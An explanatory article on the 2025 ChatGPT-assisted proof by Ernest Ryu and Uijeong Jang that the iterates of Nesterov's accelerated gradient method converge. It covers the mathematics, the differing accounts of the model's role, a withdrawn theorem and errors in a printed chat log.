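# Ernest Ryu's ChatGPT-assisted proof of the convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method (2025)

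## The open question about Nesterov's method

Nesterov's accelerated gradient method (NAG) is a procedure for finding the lowest point of a smooth convex function. Yurii Nesterov published it in 1983, and it is now used in statistics, image processing and machine learning, mostly on problems with too many variables for more elaborate methods. Nesterov proved how fast the method lowers the function's value, but for four decades nobody could prove that the points it produces converge to a single point. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), announced a proof that they do, which he had worked out largely in conversation with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The full proof is in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (2025), which Ryu wrote with his UCLA colleague Uijeong Jang.

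### Gradient descent and acceleration

The task is to minimize f(x), where x is a list of n real numbers. The function f is convex if, for any two points x and y and any θ between 0 and 1,

f(θx + (1−θ)y) ≤ θf(x) + (1−θ)f(y).

In a picture, the straight chord between two points on the graph never dips below the graph. Such a function is shaped like a bowl and has no false bottoms, but the true bottom may be flat, and then there are many minimizers (points where f takes its lowest value). The function is L-smooth if its gradient ∇f, the vector that points in the direction of steepest ascent, changes at a rate of at most L:

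‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

The number L limits how sharply the bowl can curve, and so how long a downhill step is safe. Gradient descent, which goes back to Cauchy, takes the step

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (1/L)∇f(xₖ)

over and over. NAG keeps a second sequence of points alongside the first. It starts from x₀ = y₀ and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = yₖ − (1/L)∇f(yₖ),

yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + ((tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁)(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ).

The first line is an ordinary gradient step, except that it starts from yₖ. The second line adds momentum by continuing past the new point in the direction of the latest move. The numbers tₖ set the amount of momentum. They start at t₀ = 1 and usually follow either tₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₖ²))/2 or the simpler rule tₖ = (k+2)/2. Under the simpler rule, the latest move is multiplied by k/(k+3), which is zero at the first step, about 0.77 at k = 10 and about 0.97 at k = 100.

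Write x⋆ for any minimizer and f⋆ for the minimum value. The classical guarantee for gradient descent, as Drori and Teboulle (2012), in *Performance of first-order methods for smooth convex minimization*, state it, is

f(xₖ) − f⋆ ≤ L‖x₀ − x⋆‖²/(2k),

and the one for NAG is

f(xₖ) − f⋆ ≤ 2L‖x₀ − x⋆‖²/(k+1)².

If L‖x₀ − x⋆‖² = 1, after 100 steps gradient descent is guaranteed to be within 0.005 of the minimum value and NAG within about 0.0002. Guaranteeing an error of at most one millionth takes 500,000 steps of gradient descent and about 1,400 of NAG, and each step of either method needs one gradient. Su, Boyd and Candès (2015) note in *A Differential Equation for Modeling Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* that no method using only gradients can improve on a convergence rate of order 1/k² in the worst case.

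### Values and points

Both guarantees are about the function value f(xₖ). Function-value convergence means that these values approach the minimum, f⋆, while point convergence means that the points xₖ approach one particular minimizer. Function-value convergence implies point convergence if f has a single minimizer. If f has more than one, the values could approach f⋆ while the points kept moving without settling on any one minimizer.

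The difference matters when x is the thing one wants. Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, extended NAG to functions that may have corners and tried the result, FISTA, on blurred photographs. There x is the picture, and wandering would mean a picture that kept changing after its score had stopped improving. Their analysis, like most of the work that followed, measured speed by function values. (They also described Nesterov's 1983 algorithm as "not so well known", which it certainly is not today.)

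In gradient descent, no step increases the distance to any minimizer. The points therefore stay in a bounded region and must have a cluster point, which they keep coming arbitrarily close to. Since the function values approach f⋆, that cluster point is a minimizer. The distance to it never grows and becomes arbitrarily small, so it goes to zero. With NAG, the distance can grow, because momentum carries the points past a minimizer and away from it. Su and colleagues plotted this for a bowl-shaped function of two variables. The points repeatedly overshoot the minimizer and come back, and each overshoot makes a bump in the function value.

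An artificial example shows what a proof had to rule out. Suppose f is at its minimum everywhere on the segment from −1 to 1, and a point moves along that segment in continuous time according to X(t) = sin(log t). Its speed is at most 1/t, yet it never converges. It reaches the right end at t ≈ 4.8, the left end at t ≈ 111 and the right end again at t ≈ 2,576. Each crossing takes about 23 times as long as the one before, so anyone watching a computer run would probably conclude that the point had stopped. Neither NAG nor the differential equation that models it produces this path, but the known estimates did not exclude it. The example is a variant of one in Attouch, Chbani and Riahi (2017). *Rate of Convergence of the Nesterov Accelerated Gradient Method* uses 1 + sin(log t) as a hypothetical squared distance to a minimizer.

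### The method as a differential equation

Much of the work on the question went through continuous time. Su and colleagues let the step size s, which is 1/L in the formulas above, shrink towards zero and matched step k with time t ≈ k√s. In that limit the points of NAG trace out a curve X(t) that starts at x₀ at rest and obeys

X'' + (3/t)X' + ∇f(X) = 0.

This is the Nesterov ODE. It describes something like a ball rolling in the bowl against friction that fades with time. The 3 comes from the momentum multiplier, which is close to 1 − 3/k for large k; the 3/k term becomes the friction coefficient 3/t. The ball moves slowly downhill while the friction is heavy, then oscillates once it is light.

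The differential equation is easier to analyze than the algorithm. Su and colleagues needed only a few lines to prove f(X(t)) − f⋆ ≤ 2‖x₀ − x⋆‖²/t², the continuous-time counterpart of Nesterov's guarantee. But their theorem matching X(t) to the algorithm applies only over fixed, finite time intervals, so proving that X(t) converges does not by itself prove that xₖ does. Researchers usually find a proof for the ODE first, then adapt it to the discrete steps.

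Su and colleagues also replaced the 3 by a general constant r, the damping parameter. For every r ≥ 3 they proved

f(X(t)) − f⋆ ≤ (r−1)²‖x₀ − x⋆‖²/(2t²),

a bound that is tightest at r = 3. Below 3 the 1/t² rate fails for some functions, and Attouch and colleagues later proved the slower rate 1/t^(2r/3) there. Nesterov's own choice therefore sits exactly on the boundary, with the least friction that still allows full speed. Specialists call r = 3 the critical case.

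### What researchers knew by September 2025

Point convergence was already known for r > 3. Attouch and colleagues credit the result for the ODE to May and to a team of Attouch, Chbani, Peypouquet and Redont. For the algorithm, Chambolle and Dossal proved point convergence in *On the Convergence of the Iterates of the "Fast Iterative Shrinkage/Thresholding Algorithm"* (2015), after changing the rule for tₖ so that the momentum corresponds to r > 3. Attouch and Peypouquet obtained a similar result. These theorems also hold in infinite-dimensional spaces, where they give weak convergence, the form usually proved there. In finite dimensions, weak convergence is the same as ordinary convergence.

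So a user who wanted the guarantee could take r = 4, which makes the bound on the function value a little over twice as large but leaves its order unchanged. The question remained open for the method as Nesterov wrote it and as most people run it.

Researchers openly acknowledged the gap at r = 3. Johnstone and Moulin (2015), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of FISTA with Local Linear Convergence for Sparse Optimization*, proved convergence for a modified momentum sequence and noted that convergence for the standard one "is unknown". Two years later, Attouch and colleagues called the critical case "a widely open question". Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen (2025), in *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes*, credit Attouch and co-authors with conjecturing, about a decade earlier, that the points converge. They report only partial results, which either place restrictive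 assumptions on f or apply only in one dimension. Bauschke and Moursi (2026), in *Understanding FISTA's weak convergence*, date the answer for the standard tₖ to October 2025.

Attouch and colleagues published a short proof that the ODE's path converges in one dimension, based on an idea of Redont's. In one dimension, the minimizers form an interval [a, b]. If the path eventually stays on one side of the interval, or inside it, convergence is easy to show. The hard case is a path that crosses from a to b and back infinitely often. Inside the interval, ∇f is zero and the equation reduces to tX'' + 3X' = 0. Integrating it shows that t|X'| drops by 2(b − a) with every crossing. When the path leaves the interval, it returns to the same edge with t|X'| no larger than when it left. Each round trip therefore reduces t|X'| by at least 4(b − a), and since t|X'| cannot be negative, the crossings must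 end. In two or more dimensions, the path can return to the set of minimizers at a different point from where it left, so this argument no longer works.

### Why the older route stalled

The proofs for r > 3 rest on two statements about the whole future of the path:

∫ t(f(X) − f⋆) dt < ∞ and ∫ t‖X'‖² dt < ∞.

The first comes from an energy function, a quantity that never increases along the path. Su and colleagues used

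E(t) = (2t²/(r−1))(f(X) − f⋆) + (r−1)‖X + (t/(r−1))X' − x⋆‖²

and showed that it falls at a rate of at least (2(r−3)/(r−1))·t(f(X) − f⋆). Since E starts at a finite value and cannot go below zero, the total fall is finite, and the first integral is at most (r−1)²‖x₀ − x⋆‖²/(2(r−3)). A similar calculation bounds the second integral, again only when r is greater than 3.

The second integral is the one that pins the path down. Take any minimizer z and let h(t) be half the squared distance from X(t) to z. The ODE and the convexity of f together give

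th'' + rh' ≤ t‖X'‖².

Integrating this twice shows that the increases in h over all time sum to at most a constant plus a multiple of ∫ t‖X'‖² dt. If that integral is finite, h converges, because its increases have a finite sum and it cannot fall below zero. The distance from the path to each minimizer therefore converges. One of those minimizers is a cluster point of the path, so the distance to it must converge to zero, which means the path converges to that minimizer.

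At r = 3 the first step of the argument fails. The factor r − 3 is zero, so the energy function may stop falling. The bound on the first integral grows without limit as r approaches 3. With ‖x₀ − x⋆‖ = 1, it is 4.5 at r = 4, about 22 at r = 3.1 and about 202 at r = 3.01. The algorithm has the same difficulty, with sums in place of integrals. Attouch and colleagues proved that at r = 3 both integrals are finite if the weight t is replaced by tᵖ for any p below 1, but the argument needs p = 1.

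The path sin(log t) shows why that near miss was not enough to prove convergence. Its first integral is zero because the function stays at its minimum value along the path. Its second integral has integrand cos²(log t)/t, so the total up to time T grows without limit, roughly as ½ log T. With any weight tᵖ, p < 1, in place of t, the integral is finite. The path therefore meets every estimate that Attouch and colleagues had at r = 3 for the position, the speed and the two integrals. A finite bound with the full weight t would have excluded it, but nobody could find one.

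Jang and Ryu suspected that at r = 3 the integrals could be infinite even for a path that converges. Ryu (2026), in *Nesterov Flow May Travel Infinitely Long to Converge to a Minimizer*, published an example, a convex function of two variables with a single minimizer, with proofs by an internal OpenAI model. The path spirals in towards the minimizer, but the function value eventually stays above a constant divided by t² log t. This decay is just slow enough to make both integrals infinite. Ryu concludes that the earlier attempts followed "an unviable path". That is right for convex differentiable functions in general, but the gradient in the example changes too abruptly near the minimizer for the function to be L-smooth. The example therefore does not settle whether the integrals can diverge for the functions on which NAG has its guarantee.

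The October 2025 proof returns to the energy function and uses neither integral. At r = 3, this function still never increases, whichever minimizer is used as x⋆. Along sin(log t) it would rise and fall forever, so Su and colleagues' paper already contained what was needed to rule out that path.

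## The proof, step by step

Jang and Ryu's theorem applies to every L-smooth convex function f of n real variables that has at least one minimizer. From any starting point, both sequences of NAG converge to the same minimizer:

xₖ → x∞ and yₖ → x∞, with f(x∞) = f⋆.

The momentum numbers must start at t₀ = 1, grow without limit and satisfy tₖ₊₁² − tₖ₊₁ ≤ tₖ². Both usual rules meet these conditions. The square-root rule makes the inequality an equality, and with tₖ = (k+2)/2 the left side is 1/4 less than the right. The theorem therefore needs no change to the momentum, and it needs no further assumption on f. The proof starts with the Nesterov ODE at r = 3, where f only has to be convex and differentiable, and then adapts the argument to the algorithm.

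### An energy for every minimizer

For any minimizer z, let

E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − f⋆) + ½‖tX' + 2(X − z)‖².

This is Su and colleagues' energy function at r = 3, with the choice of minimizer now visible in the notation. Differentiating it shows why it never increases. The first term gives 2t(f(X) − f⋆) + t²⟨∇f(X), X'⟩, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. The vector inside the norm has derivative tX'' + 3X', which equals −t∇f(X) by the ODE. The second term therefore gives −t²⟨∇f(X), X'⟩ − 2t⟨∇f(X), X − z⟩. The parts containing X' cancel, leaving

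E_z'(t) = 2t(f(X) − f⋆ − ⟨∇f(X), X − z⟩).

The bracket is never positive, because a convex function lies above its tangent planes. E_z never increases and cannot fall below zero, so it converges for every minimizer z.

The proof also needs the path to stay in a bounded region. Jang and Ryu take this from Attouch and colleagues, but it also follows quickly from the energy. At t = 0 the energy is 2‖x₀ − z‖², so the vector tX' + 2(X − z) is never longer than 2‖x₀ − z‖. Multiplying this vector by t gives the derivative of t²(X − z). Integrating from 0 to t then gives t²‖X(t) − z‖ ≤ t²‖x₀ − z‖, so the path never gets farther from the minimizer z than it was at the start.

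As with gradient descent, the bounded path has a cluster point, and every cluster point is a minimizer. If there is only one cluster point, the path converges to it. The remaining step is to show that there cannot be two.

### Subtracting two energies

Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are both cluster points. Both are minimizers, so each has its own energy. Write h₁ = ‖X − z₁‖² and h₂ = ‖X − z₂‖² for the squared distances. Expanding the square in the energy gives, for i = 1 and i = 2,

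t²(f(X) − f⋆) + ½t²‖X'‖² + thᵢ' + 2hᵢ.

The first two terms are the same for both minimizers. Subtracting one energy from the other removes them and leaves

t(h₁ − h₂)' + 2(h₁ − h₂) = H(t),

where H is the difference of the two energies. Both energies converge, so H does too. Apart from a factor of t and a constant, the terms that cancel are the integrands of the two integrals that the older proofs had to bound. Here it makes no difference whether those integrals are finite.

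Multiplying the equation by t turns its left side into the derivative of t²(h₁ − h₂). Integrating from 0 to t then gives

h₁(t) − h₂(t) = (1/t²) ∫₀ᵗ sH(s) ds.

The right side is half of a weighted average of H over times from 0 to t. Later times get more weight, with three quarters of the total falling after t/2 and 99% after t/10. As t grows, the early values of H lose their influence and the average approaches the limit of H, so h₁ − h₂ converges to half that limit.

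When the path is close to z₁, h₁ is near 0 and h₂ is near ‖z₁ − z₂‖², so h₁ − h₂ is near −‖z₁ − z₂‖². When the path is close to z₂, h₁ − h₂ is near +‖z₁ − z₂‖². Both happen arbitrarily late, and h₁ − h₂ has a limit, so the two values must be equal. Therefore ‖z₁ − z₂‖ = 0, and the two cluster points are the same.

The older argument had to prove that the distance to each minimizer converges. This proof needs only the weaker fact that the difference between the squared distances to two minimizers, z₁ and z₂, converges. That difference depends on X only through its position along the direction from z₁ to z₂, so the proof tracks that one coordinate and ignores any perpendicular motion. The convergence of the individual distances then follows.

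The path X = sin(log t) from the previous section shows the argument at work. Take the two ends of its flat stretch, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1. Then h₁ − h₂ = (X − 1)² − (X + 1)² = −4X, and the left side of the equation is

−4cos(log t) − 8sin(log t).

This swings between about −8.9 and 8.9 forever, whereas for a solution of the ODE it would have to settle. The energy for z₁ alone is enough to rule the path out. It is 0 whenever the path is at the right end and 8 whenever it is at the left end, so it repeatedly rises, which is impossible for a solution of the ODE. Slowing the path to sin(log log t) makes the cosine term fade, but the term −8sin(log log t) keeps swinging, so the total still doesn't settle.

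The same subtraction works for every r ≥ 3, with r − 1 in place of the 2 in the equation. When r is below 3, the energy may increase. Jang and Ryu withdrew an earlier claim about the range from 1 to 3 and leave that case open.

### From the path to the algorithm

The discrete proof uses an equivalent form of NAG with a third sequence, which starts at z₀ = x₀ and adds up the gradients with growing weights:

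zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − (tₖ/L)∇f(yₖ).

(The letter z now belongs to this sequence, so the minimizers below are a and b.) A little algebra shows that

zₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + (tₖ − 1)(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ).

In other words, zₖ₊₁ lies ahead of xₖ₊₁ in the direction of the latest move, at tₖ − 1 times the length of that move. In continuous time its counterpart is X + (t/2)X', which is also the moving part of the vector in the energy function. The discrete energy is

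Eₖ(a) = tₖ₋₁²(f(xₖ) − f⋆) + (L/2)‖zₖ − a‖², with t₋₁ = 0.

Moursi, Naguib and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Methods in the affine-quadratic case*, write out the classical reason why it never increases. Let p = (1 − 1/tₖ)xₖ + (1/tₖ)a, a point between xₖ and the minimizer. Because xₖ₊₁ comes from a gradient step at yₖ, smoothness and convexity give

f(p) − f(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (L/2)(‖p − xₖ₊₁‖² − ‖p − yₖ‖²).

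Multiply both sides by tₖ². The right side becomes exactly (L/2)(‖zₖ₊₁ − a‖² − ‖zₖ − a‖²). By convexity, the left side is at most

(tₖ² − tₖ)(f(xₖ) − f⋆) − tₖ²(f(xₖ₊₁) − f⋆).

The condition on the momentum numbers says that tₖ² − tₖ is at most tₖ₋₁². Making that replacement and rearranging gives Eₖ₊₁(a) ≤ Eₖ(a).

The energy starts at (L/2)‖x₀ − a‖², so no zₖ is farther from a than x₀ is. Each xₖ₊₁ is an average of xₖ and zₖ₊₁, with weights 1 − 1/tₖ and 1/tₖ, so under the usual rules for choosing tₖ, the xₖ also stay within that distance of a. The xₖ therefore have cluster points, which are minimizers because f(xₖ) approaches f⋆.

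Now let a and b be two cluster points, and set

hₖ = ‖xₖ − a‖² − ‖xₖ − b‖² and Hₖ = Eₖ(a) − Eₖ(b).

The function values cancel in Hₖ, as they did in continuous time. What remains is L/2 times the same expression as hₖ, with zₖ in place of xₖ. The squares of xₖ and zₖ cancel too, so both expressions are linear in the point apart from a constant, and the formula for zₖ₊₁ carries over to them:

hₖ₊₁ + (tₖ − 1)(hₖ₊₁ − hₖ) = (2/L)Hₖ₊₁.

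The right side converges. The proof is complete once this forces hₖ to converge.

### The averaging lemma

In continuous time, one integration was enough at this point. The discrete proof uses a lemma that Boţ, Chenchene and colleagues (2025) had published five months earlier in *Accelerating Diagonal Methods for Bilevel Optimization*, where the task is to pick, among the minimizers of one function, the one that makes a second function smallest. Let φₖ be positive numbers for which the sum of 1/φₖ is infinite. If

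gₖ = hₖ₊₁ + φₖ(hₖ₊₁ − hₖ)

converges to c, then hₖ converges to c as well.

Bauschke and Moursi give an elementary proof. Solving for hₖ₊₁ gives

hₖ₊₁ = (1/(1+φₖ))gₖ + (φₖ/(1+φₖ))hₖ,

so each new value is an average of the previous value and gₖ. After many steps, hₖ is a weighted average of all the earlier g's plus a remnant of its starting value. Each step multiplies the remnant by φₖ/(1+φₖ), and the product of these factors goes to zero exactly when the sum of 1/φₖ is infinite. For NAG, φₖ = tₖ − 1 and the factor is 1 − 1/tₖ. Under the rule tₖ = (k+2)/2 this equals k/(k+2), and the steps from k = 1 to k = 100 shrink the remnant to about 0.0002 of its original size.

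The lemma fails if the sum is finite. Bauschke and Moursi show this with φₖ = k², h₁ = 1 and every gₖ = 0. In this example hₖ converges to π/sinh(π), about 0.272, instead of 0, because each new gₖ gets too little weight for the effect of h₁ to die out.

NAG cannot run into this problem because its momentum numbers tₖ cannot grow too fast for the lemma. The condition tₖ₊₁² − tₖ₊₁ ≤ tₖ², which keeps the energy from rising, also implies tₖ₊₁ ≤ tₖ + 1, and therefore tₖ ≤ k + 1. Starting from the first k where tₖ exceeds 1, the sum of 1/(tₖ − 1) is at least the corresponding sum of 1/k, which is infinite.

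Therefore hₖ converges. When xₖ is near a, hₖ is close to −‖a − b‖², and when xₖ is near b, it is close to ‖a − b‖², so a = b and xₖ converges. The distance between yₖ and xₖ is ‖zₖ − xₖ‖/tₖ, which goes to zero, so yₖ converges to the same point.

In their proof for the algorithm, Boţ and colleagues also subtract two energies, but they make the averaging explicit. Under the square-root rule, xₖ₊₁ is the weighted average of z₁, …, zₖ₊₁, with weights t₀, …, tₖ. This formula is the discrete form of the integral above, and it gives both boundedness and convergence.

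### Other accelerated methods

The argument needs an energy that never increases and in which the minimizer appears only through its distance to an auxiliary point. Kim and Fessler's optimized gradient method has such an energy. The method adds a second correction to the update of yₖ and halves NAG's worst-case bound on the function value. Jang and Ryu prove that its points converge too. The equation for the difference of squared distances contains an extra term proportional to Hₖ − Hₖ₋₁, but that term goes to zero because Hₖ converges. Their version omits a final step that the method needs to reach the best possible bound exactly.

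*A Nesterov-Accelerated Primal-Dual Splitting Algorithm for Convex Nonsmooth Optimization* (2026) reuses the comparison of two cluster points to prove that an accelerated proximal gradient method related to FISTA converges.

### Speed, and which minimizer

The theorem gives no rate of convergence for the points. The proof uses the fact that the energies have limits, but does not estimate how quickly they approach those limits. No bound that depends only on L, the number of steps and the starting distance can guarantee that the points are close to their limit. For example, suppose NAG runs with L = 1 on the one-dimensional function f(x) = ½·10⁻⁸x², starting at x₀ = 1. The function value is tiny from the start, but because the slope is so small, the point covers only about 0.1% of the distance to the minimizer at 0 in 1,000 steps. An even smaller slope can make progress arbitrarily slow.

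A path can converge and still be infinitely long, as Ryu's spiral example shows. Near the minimizer, the function depends only on the distance r from it, so there is no sideways force, and t³ times the angular momentum stays constant. The sideways speed is therefore a constant divided by t³r. Since r shrinks at least as fast as (log t)/t², that speed is at least a constant divided by t log t, and its integral is infinite. The path approaches the minimizer quickly but keeps circling it. For quadratic functions, however, Ryu shows that the length is always finite.

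The theorem also leaves open which minimizer the points reach. Moursi and colleagues show that for quadratic functions in finite dimensions, with or without linear equality constraints, the accelerated method converges to the minimizer nearest the starting point, just as the plain method does. They also show that this can fail for other functions. Their example minimizes half the squared distance to the quadrant where both coordinates are non-negative, among points on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The constraint makes the method FISTA, to which Boţ and colleagues extended the theorem. The minimizers form the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Starting from (5, 0), the plain method converges to the near end, (1, 0). The accelerated method reaches the segment with momentum, and because the gradient is zero there, it continues past the near end and converges to (19/32, 13/32).

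That result is for tₖ = (k+2)/2. With the square-root rule and the same starting point, Bauschke and Moursi computed a limit of about (0.483, 0.517). So two standard versions of the method, both covered by the convergence theorem, approach different solutions of the same problem.

The starting point also matters in practice. Moursi and colleagues used FISTA to restore a 256-by-256-pixel frame of a Popeye cartoon with 40% of its pixels missing. They set up the problem to have many exact solutions. Runs from an all-zeros image, an all-ones image and a random image all met the same strict stopping test but produced different pictures, and the one from the random start was noisier.

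## What ChatGPT did, what the authors did, and what checking missed

Ryu found the continuous-time proof in about twelve hours of work with ChatGPT, spread over three days. He had already spent more than 40 hours on the problem without AI and made no progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. The accounts of those twelve hours, from Jang and Ryu's paper and from OpenAI, differ on who took the decisive step.

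### Three evenings

Ryu had been trying out ChatGPT since 2023. OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026) describes his first experiments, in which ChatGPT left out some constraints when he asked it to formulate scheduling problems mathematically. By 2025 newer models solved the same kind of problem reliably, and he began asking for proofs of known results that he needed for his lectures. To test ChatGPT on research, he wanted an open problem that others had attempted but that might still have a short proof. Such a problem suited ChatGPT, which could quickly produce short arguments that a specialist could quickly judge.

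Ryu worked from eight to midnight on three consecutive evenings, after his son had gone to bed, and started with the differential equation instead of the algorithm. ChatGPT's first proof contained a calculation mistake. Ryu corrected it, collected the correct steps in a growing prompt, and asked for more. Jang and Ryu estimate that about 80% of the arguments ChatGPT produced were wrong. They had ChatGPT develop the useful parts of new ideas, even partly wrong ones, and dropped an approach when it seemed exhausted. They went through nearly a dozen approaches before one worked.

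Ryu also used ChatGPT to check its own arguments, and found that this worked better in a new chat than in the one that had produced the argument. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025), this kept errors from accumulating. A new chat doesn't contain the earlier mistakes, so it can't build on them, but it uses the same model and may miss the same things. Ryu then checked the details himself, and a student verified the proof before he announced it.

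The proof for the algorithm came afterwards and took much less work. Jang and Ryu gave ChatGPT the finished continuous-time proof in LaTeX (the typesetting language mathematicians use for papers), stated the discrete theorem, and told it to prove the theorem using the ideas in that proof. According to OpenAI Academy, one prompt was enough. That is plausible, since the discrete energy was classical and the averaging lemma was already in print. Most of the work had been finding the continuous-time proof at r = 3, which nobody had before. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the case as if that proof had been known from the start and ChatGPT had only extended it.

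### Who found the argument

Jang and Ryu write in their paper that they filtered out wrong arguments, assembled the facts that held up, picked out promising approaches and decided when to abandon one. They credit ChatGPT with generating candidate arguments, speeding up the search and producing "the final proof argument".

OpenAI's article of November 24, 2025 credited the model with less. It describes the turning point as the model's proposal to restructure the equations, which "was not correct as written". Ryu saw something useful in the proposal's structure, worked it out rigorously on his own and then asked the model targeted questions. The article quotes him as saying that GPT-5 suggested several of the key steps, but adds that it could not assemble them into a complete proof. Ten weeks later, OpenAI Academy gave yet another version of the same evenings, in which Ryu guided the AI "to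 the point where it cracked the problem" after the model made a small leap on the third night that "looked different" from its earlier attempts.

The accounts can be partly reconciled. The model could have made a flawed suggestion, Ryu could have corrected it, and ChatGPT could then have produced the final argument using his correction. But this would conflict with OpenAI's statement that the model could not assemble the proof. Jang and Ryu's version has the advantage of being written by the people who did the work, within days of finishing. Ryu also posted chat logs with his announcement, so readers don't have to rely on summaries alone. Jang's contribution is less clear because the paper refers to "the authors" throughout and neither of OpenAI's articles names Jang.

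OpenAI's November article claims less for ChatGPT than the paper does, even though OpenAI sells ChatGPT and had an obvious interest in the story. But the article's main message was that experts get good results from the product, and a story in which Ryu's judgment was essential supported that message well.

OpenAI Academy reported on February 2, 2026, that Ryu had joined OpenAI's synthetic data team, where he works mainly on improving the model's mathematics. The November article had presented him only as a UCLA professor, so the first version of the paper appeared before any public sign of the job. In April, OpenAI Podcast's *What happens now that AI is good at math?* (2026) introduced him as an OpenAI researcher. His present position at UCLA is less clear, since The Decoder calls him a former professor there and the department's page, UCLA's *Ernest Ryu*, lists him as an assistant professor.

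### The time saved, and the credit

Ryu told OpenAI that the proof could have taken him weeks of focused work without the model. He also estimated that the model made him three to ten times faster. At that rate, the twelve hours he spent with it would have been 36 to 120 hours unaided, or one to three working weeks, so the two estimates agree. Both are his own guesses about how long the proof would have taken without AI, and the 40 hours he spent working without it led to nothing.

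Ryu doubted that he would have done the work without ChatGPT, "because after three days of trying hard, I would have given up." With ChatGPT, he kept getting new ideas and the problem kept looking solvable, so he carried on. If he is right, ChatGPT helped partly by keeping an expert working on a problem he would otherwise have abandoned. The theorem might still have been proved without him, since Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen proved it at about the same time.

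The paper's abstract states that ChatGPT "heavily assisted" the discovery, but the model is not an author. Ryu considered how to credit it and decided that he had used it as a tool. He also thought the paper should look like a traditional one, to persuade traditional mathematicians that such tools are useful. He wrote the text himself. Treating ChatGPT as only a tool is open to argument, since Jang and Ryu describe it as producing the final argument, which would normally earn a human collaborator authorship. But an author also answers for mistakes, and ChatGPT could not do that when one of the paper's theorems turned out to have no valid proof.

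### A test with a single prompt

Jang and Ryu later tried to get the continuous-time result with less human steering, using a single prompt by the computer scientist James R. Lee that included a hint to consider pairs of cluster points. ChatGPT succeeded on the third trial, but it failed when they asked it directly for the discrete case.

The hint reveals a good deal of the solution. Most earlier work used one minimizer at a time, and once a solver considers two cluster points, each with its own energy, comparing the energies is natural to try. The prompt did not include the step of subtracting them, so the model still had to find that step and carry it out. But whoever wrote the hint already knew the solution. In October, Ryu had no such hint to give, and he spent much of his twelve hours on approaches that failed.

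Three trials also give little evidence of how reliably the prompt works. The first success came on the third trial, and the chance of that would be about 8% if the model succeeded 10% of the time and about 6% if it succeeded 70% of the time.

ChatGPT needed one prompt to produce the discrete proof when it had the continuous-time proof to work from, but it failed when tested without that proof. This suggests that the human decision to start with the differential equation mattered, even though it is a standard choice in this field.

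Nobody can now repeat the test under the same conditions, because the proof has been public since October 2025. A newer model may have been trained on it, and a model with web access can look it up, so a success today would not show that the model found the argument itself.

### The withdrawn theorem for r below 3

The first version of the paper also contained a theorem that extended the continuous-time result to damping parameters r between 1 and 3, provided the set of minimizers is bounded. Jang and Ryu withdrew the theorem in version 2, published in January 2026, and blamed insufficient checking of ChatGPT's output.

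Jang and Ryu had obtained this theorem in the same way as the discrete one, by giving ChatGPT the proof for r = 3 and asking it to extend it. They described both steps as "relatively straightforward". Their difficulty at the time was showing that the path stays in a bounded region when r is below 3, where the energy argument used at r = 3 fails. ChatGPT could not find another argument. Jang and Ryu then looked for a simple one themselves, found none, and left the general case open. They had checked this part carefully, but the mistake was in a part for which ChatGPT had supplied a proof.

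Assuming that the minimizers form a bounded set is enough to prove that X stays bounded. The quantity f(X) + ½‖X'‖² never increases, so f(X) stays below a fixed level. If a convex function's minimizers form a bounded set, so do the points where its value is below any given level.

On a reading of the published proof, the gap comes after this, in the last step. For r between 1 and 3, the following energy never increases:

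E_z(t) = tʳ⁻³ [t²(f(X) − f⋆) + ½‖tX' + (r−1)(X − z)‖² + ½(r−1)(3−r)‖X − z‖²].

At r = 3 it becomes the energy of the previous section. As there, let h₁ and h₂ be the squared distances from the path to two cluster points, and let H be the difference of the two energies. Subtracting gives

t(h₁ − h₂)' + 2(h₁ − h₂) = (2/(r−1)) t³⁻ʳ H(t).

H converges, as before. Its limit must be zero, because otherwise h₁ − h₂ would grow like t³⁻ʳ, which is impossible for a bounded path. The proof now requires h₁ − h₂ to converge. At r = 3 the factor t³⁻ʳ equals 1, so the right side converges and the averaging argument completes the proof. Below 3 the factor grows without limit while H tends to zero, so their product need not converge. The argument shows only that h₁ − h₂ is o(t³⁻ʳ), meaning that it grows more slowly than t³⁻ʳ. Every bounded quantity has that property, including one that oscillates forever,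 so the step adds nothing to the boundedness that the theorem already assumed.

The path sin(log t) from the earlier sections shows the gap. With r = 2 and the two ends of its flat stretch, 1 and −1, H is at most about 4.5/t. H therefore tends to zero, as the withdrawn proof requires, but the path still moves back and forth forever. The path is not a solution of the ODE, but H tending to zero is not enough to rule it out.

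The two versions also treat r = 1 differently. In the first, Jang and Ryu describe the extension as covering only r > 1 in their account of how they used ChatGPT. Excluding r = 1 makes sense because at that value the energy above reduces to f(X) − f⋆ + ½‖X'‖², which is the same for every minimizer, so subtracting two energies gives zero.

None of this affects the theorem for r = 3 or the one for the algorithm, because neither proof contains a growing factor. But the withdrawn theorem was in the paper for about three months. In its November article, published during that time, OpenAI praised Ryu's willingness to "double-,triple-, and quadruple-check" the model's reasoning. The February article came out after the withdrawal and does not mention it.

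### The gap in the printed chat log

In version 2, Jang and Ryu also print a ChatGPT log as a correct proof of the continuous-time theorem at r = 3. The conclusion and central idea are correct, but two steps appear to fail as printed. Both can be repaired with the argument Jang and Ryu give elsewhere in the paper.

For each minimizer z, the log contains an energy F_z that resembles E_z but also subtracts the integral of s(f(X(s)) − f⋆) over the time elapsed so far. ChatGPT argued that F_z converges because it never increases and is bounded below. The lower bound is unsupported. E_z cannot fall below zero, but the amount subtracted in F_z keeps growing, so F_z is bounded below only if the integral is finite. This is the first of the two integrals the older proofs depended on, and Jang and Ryu state that nobody knows whether it is finite at r = 3. In Ryu's later spiral example it is infinite,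 and F_z falls without limit.

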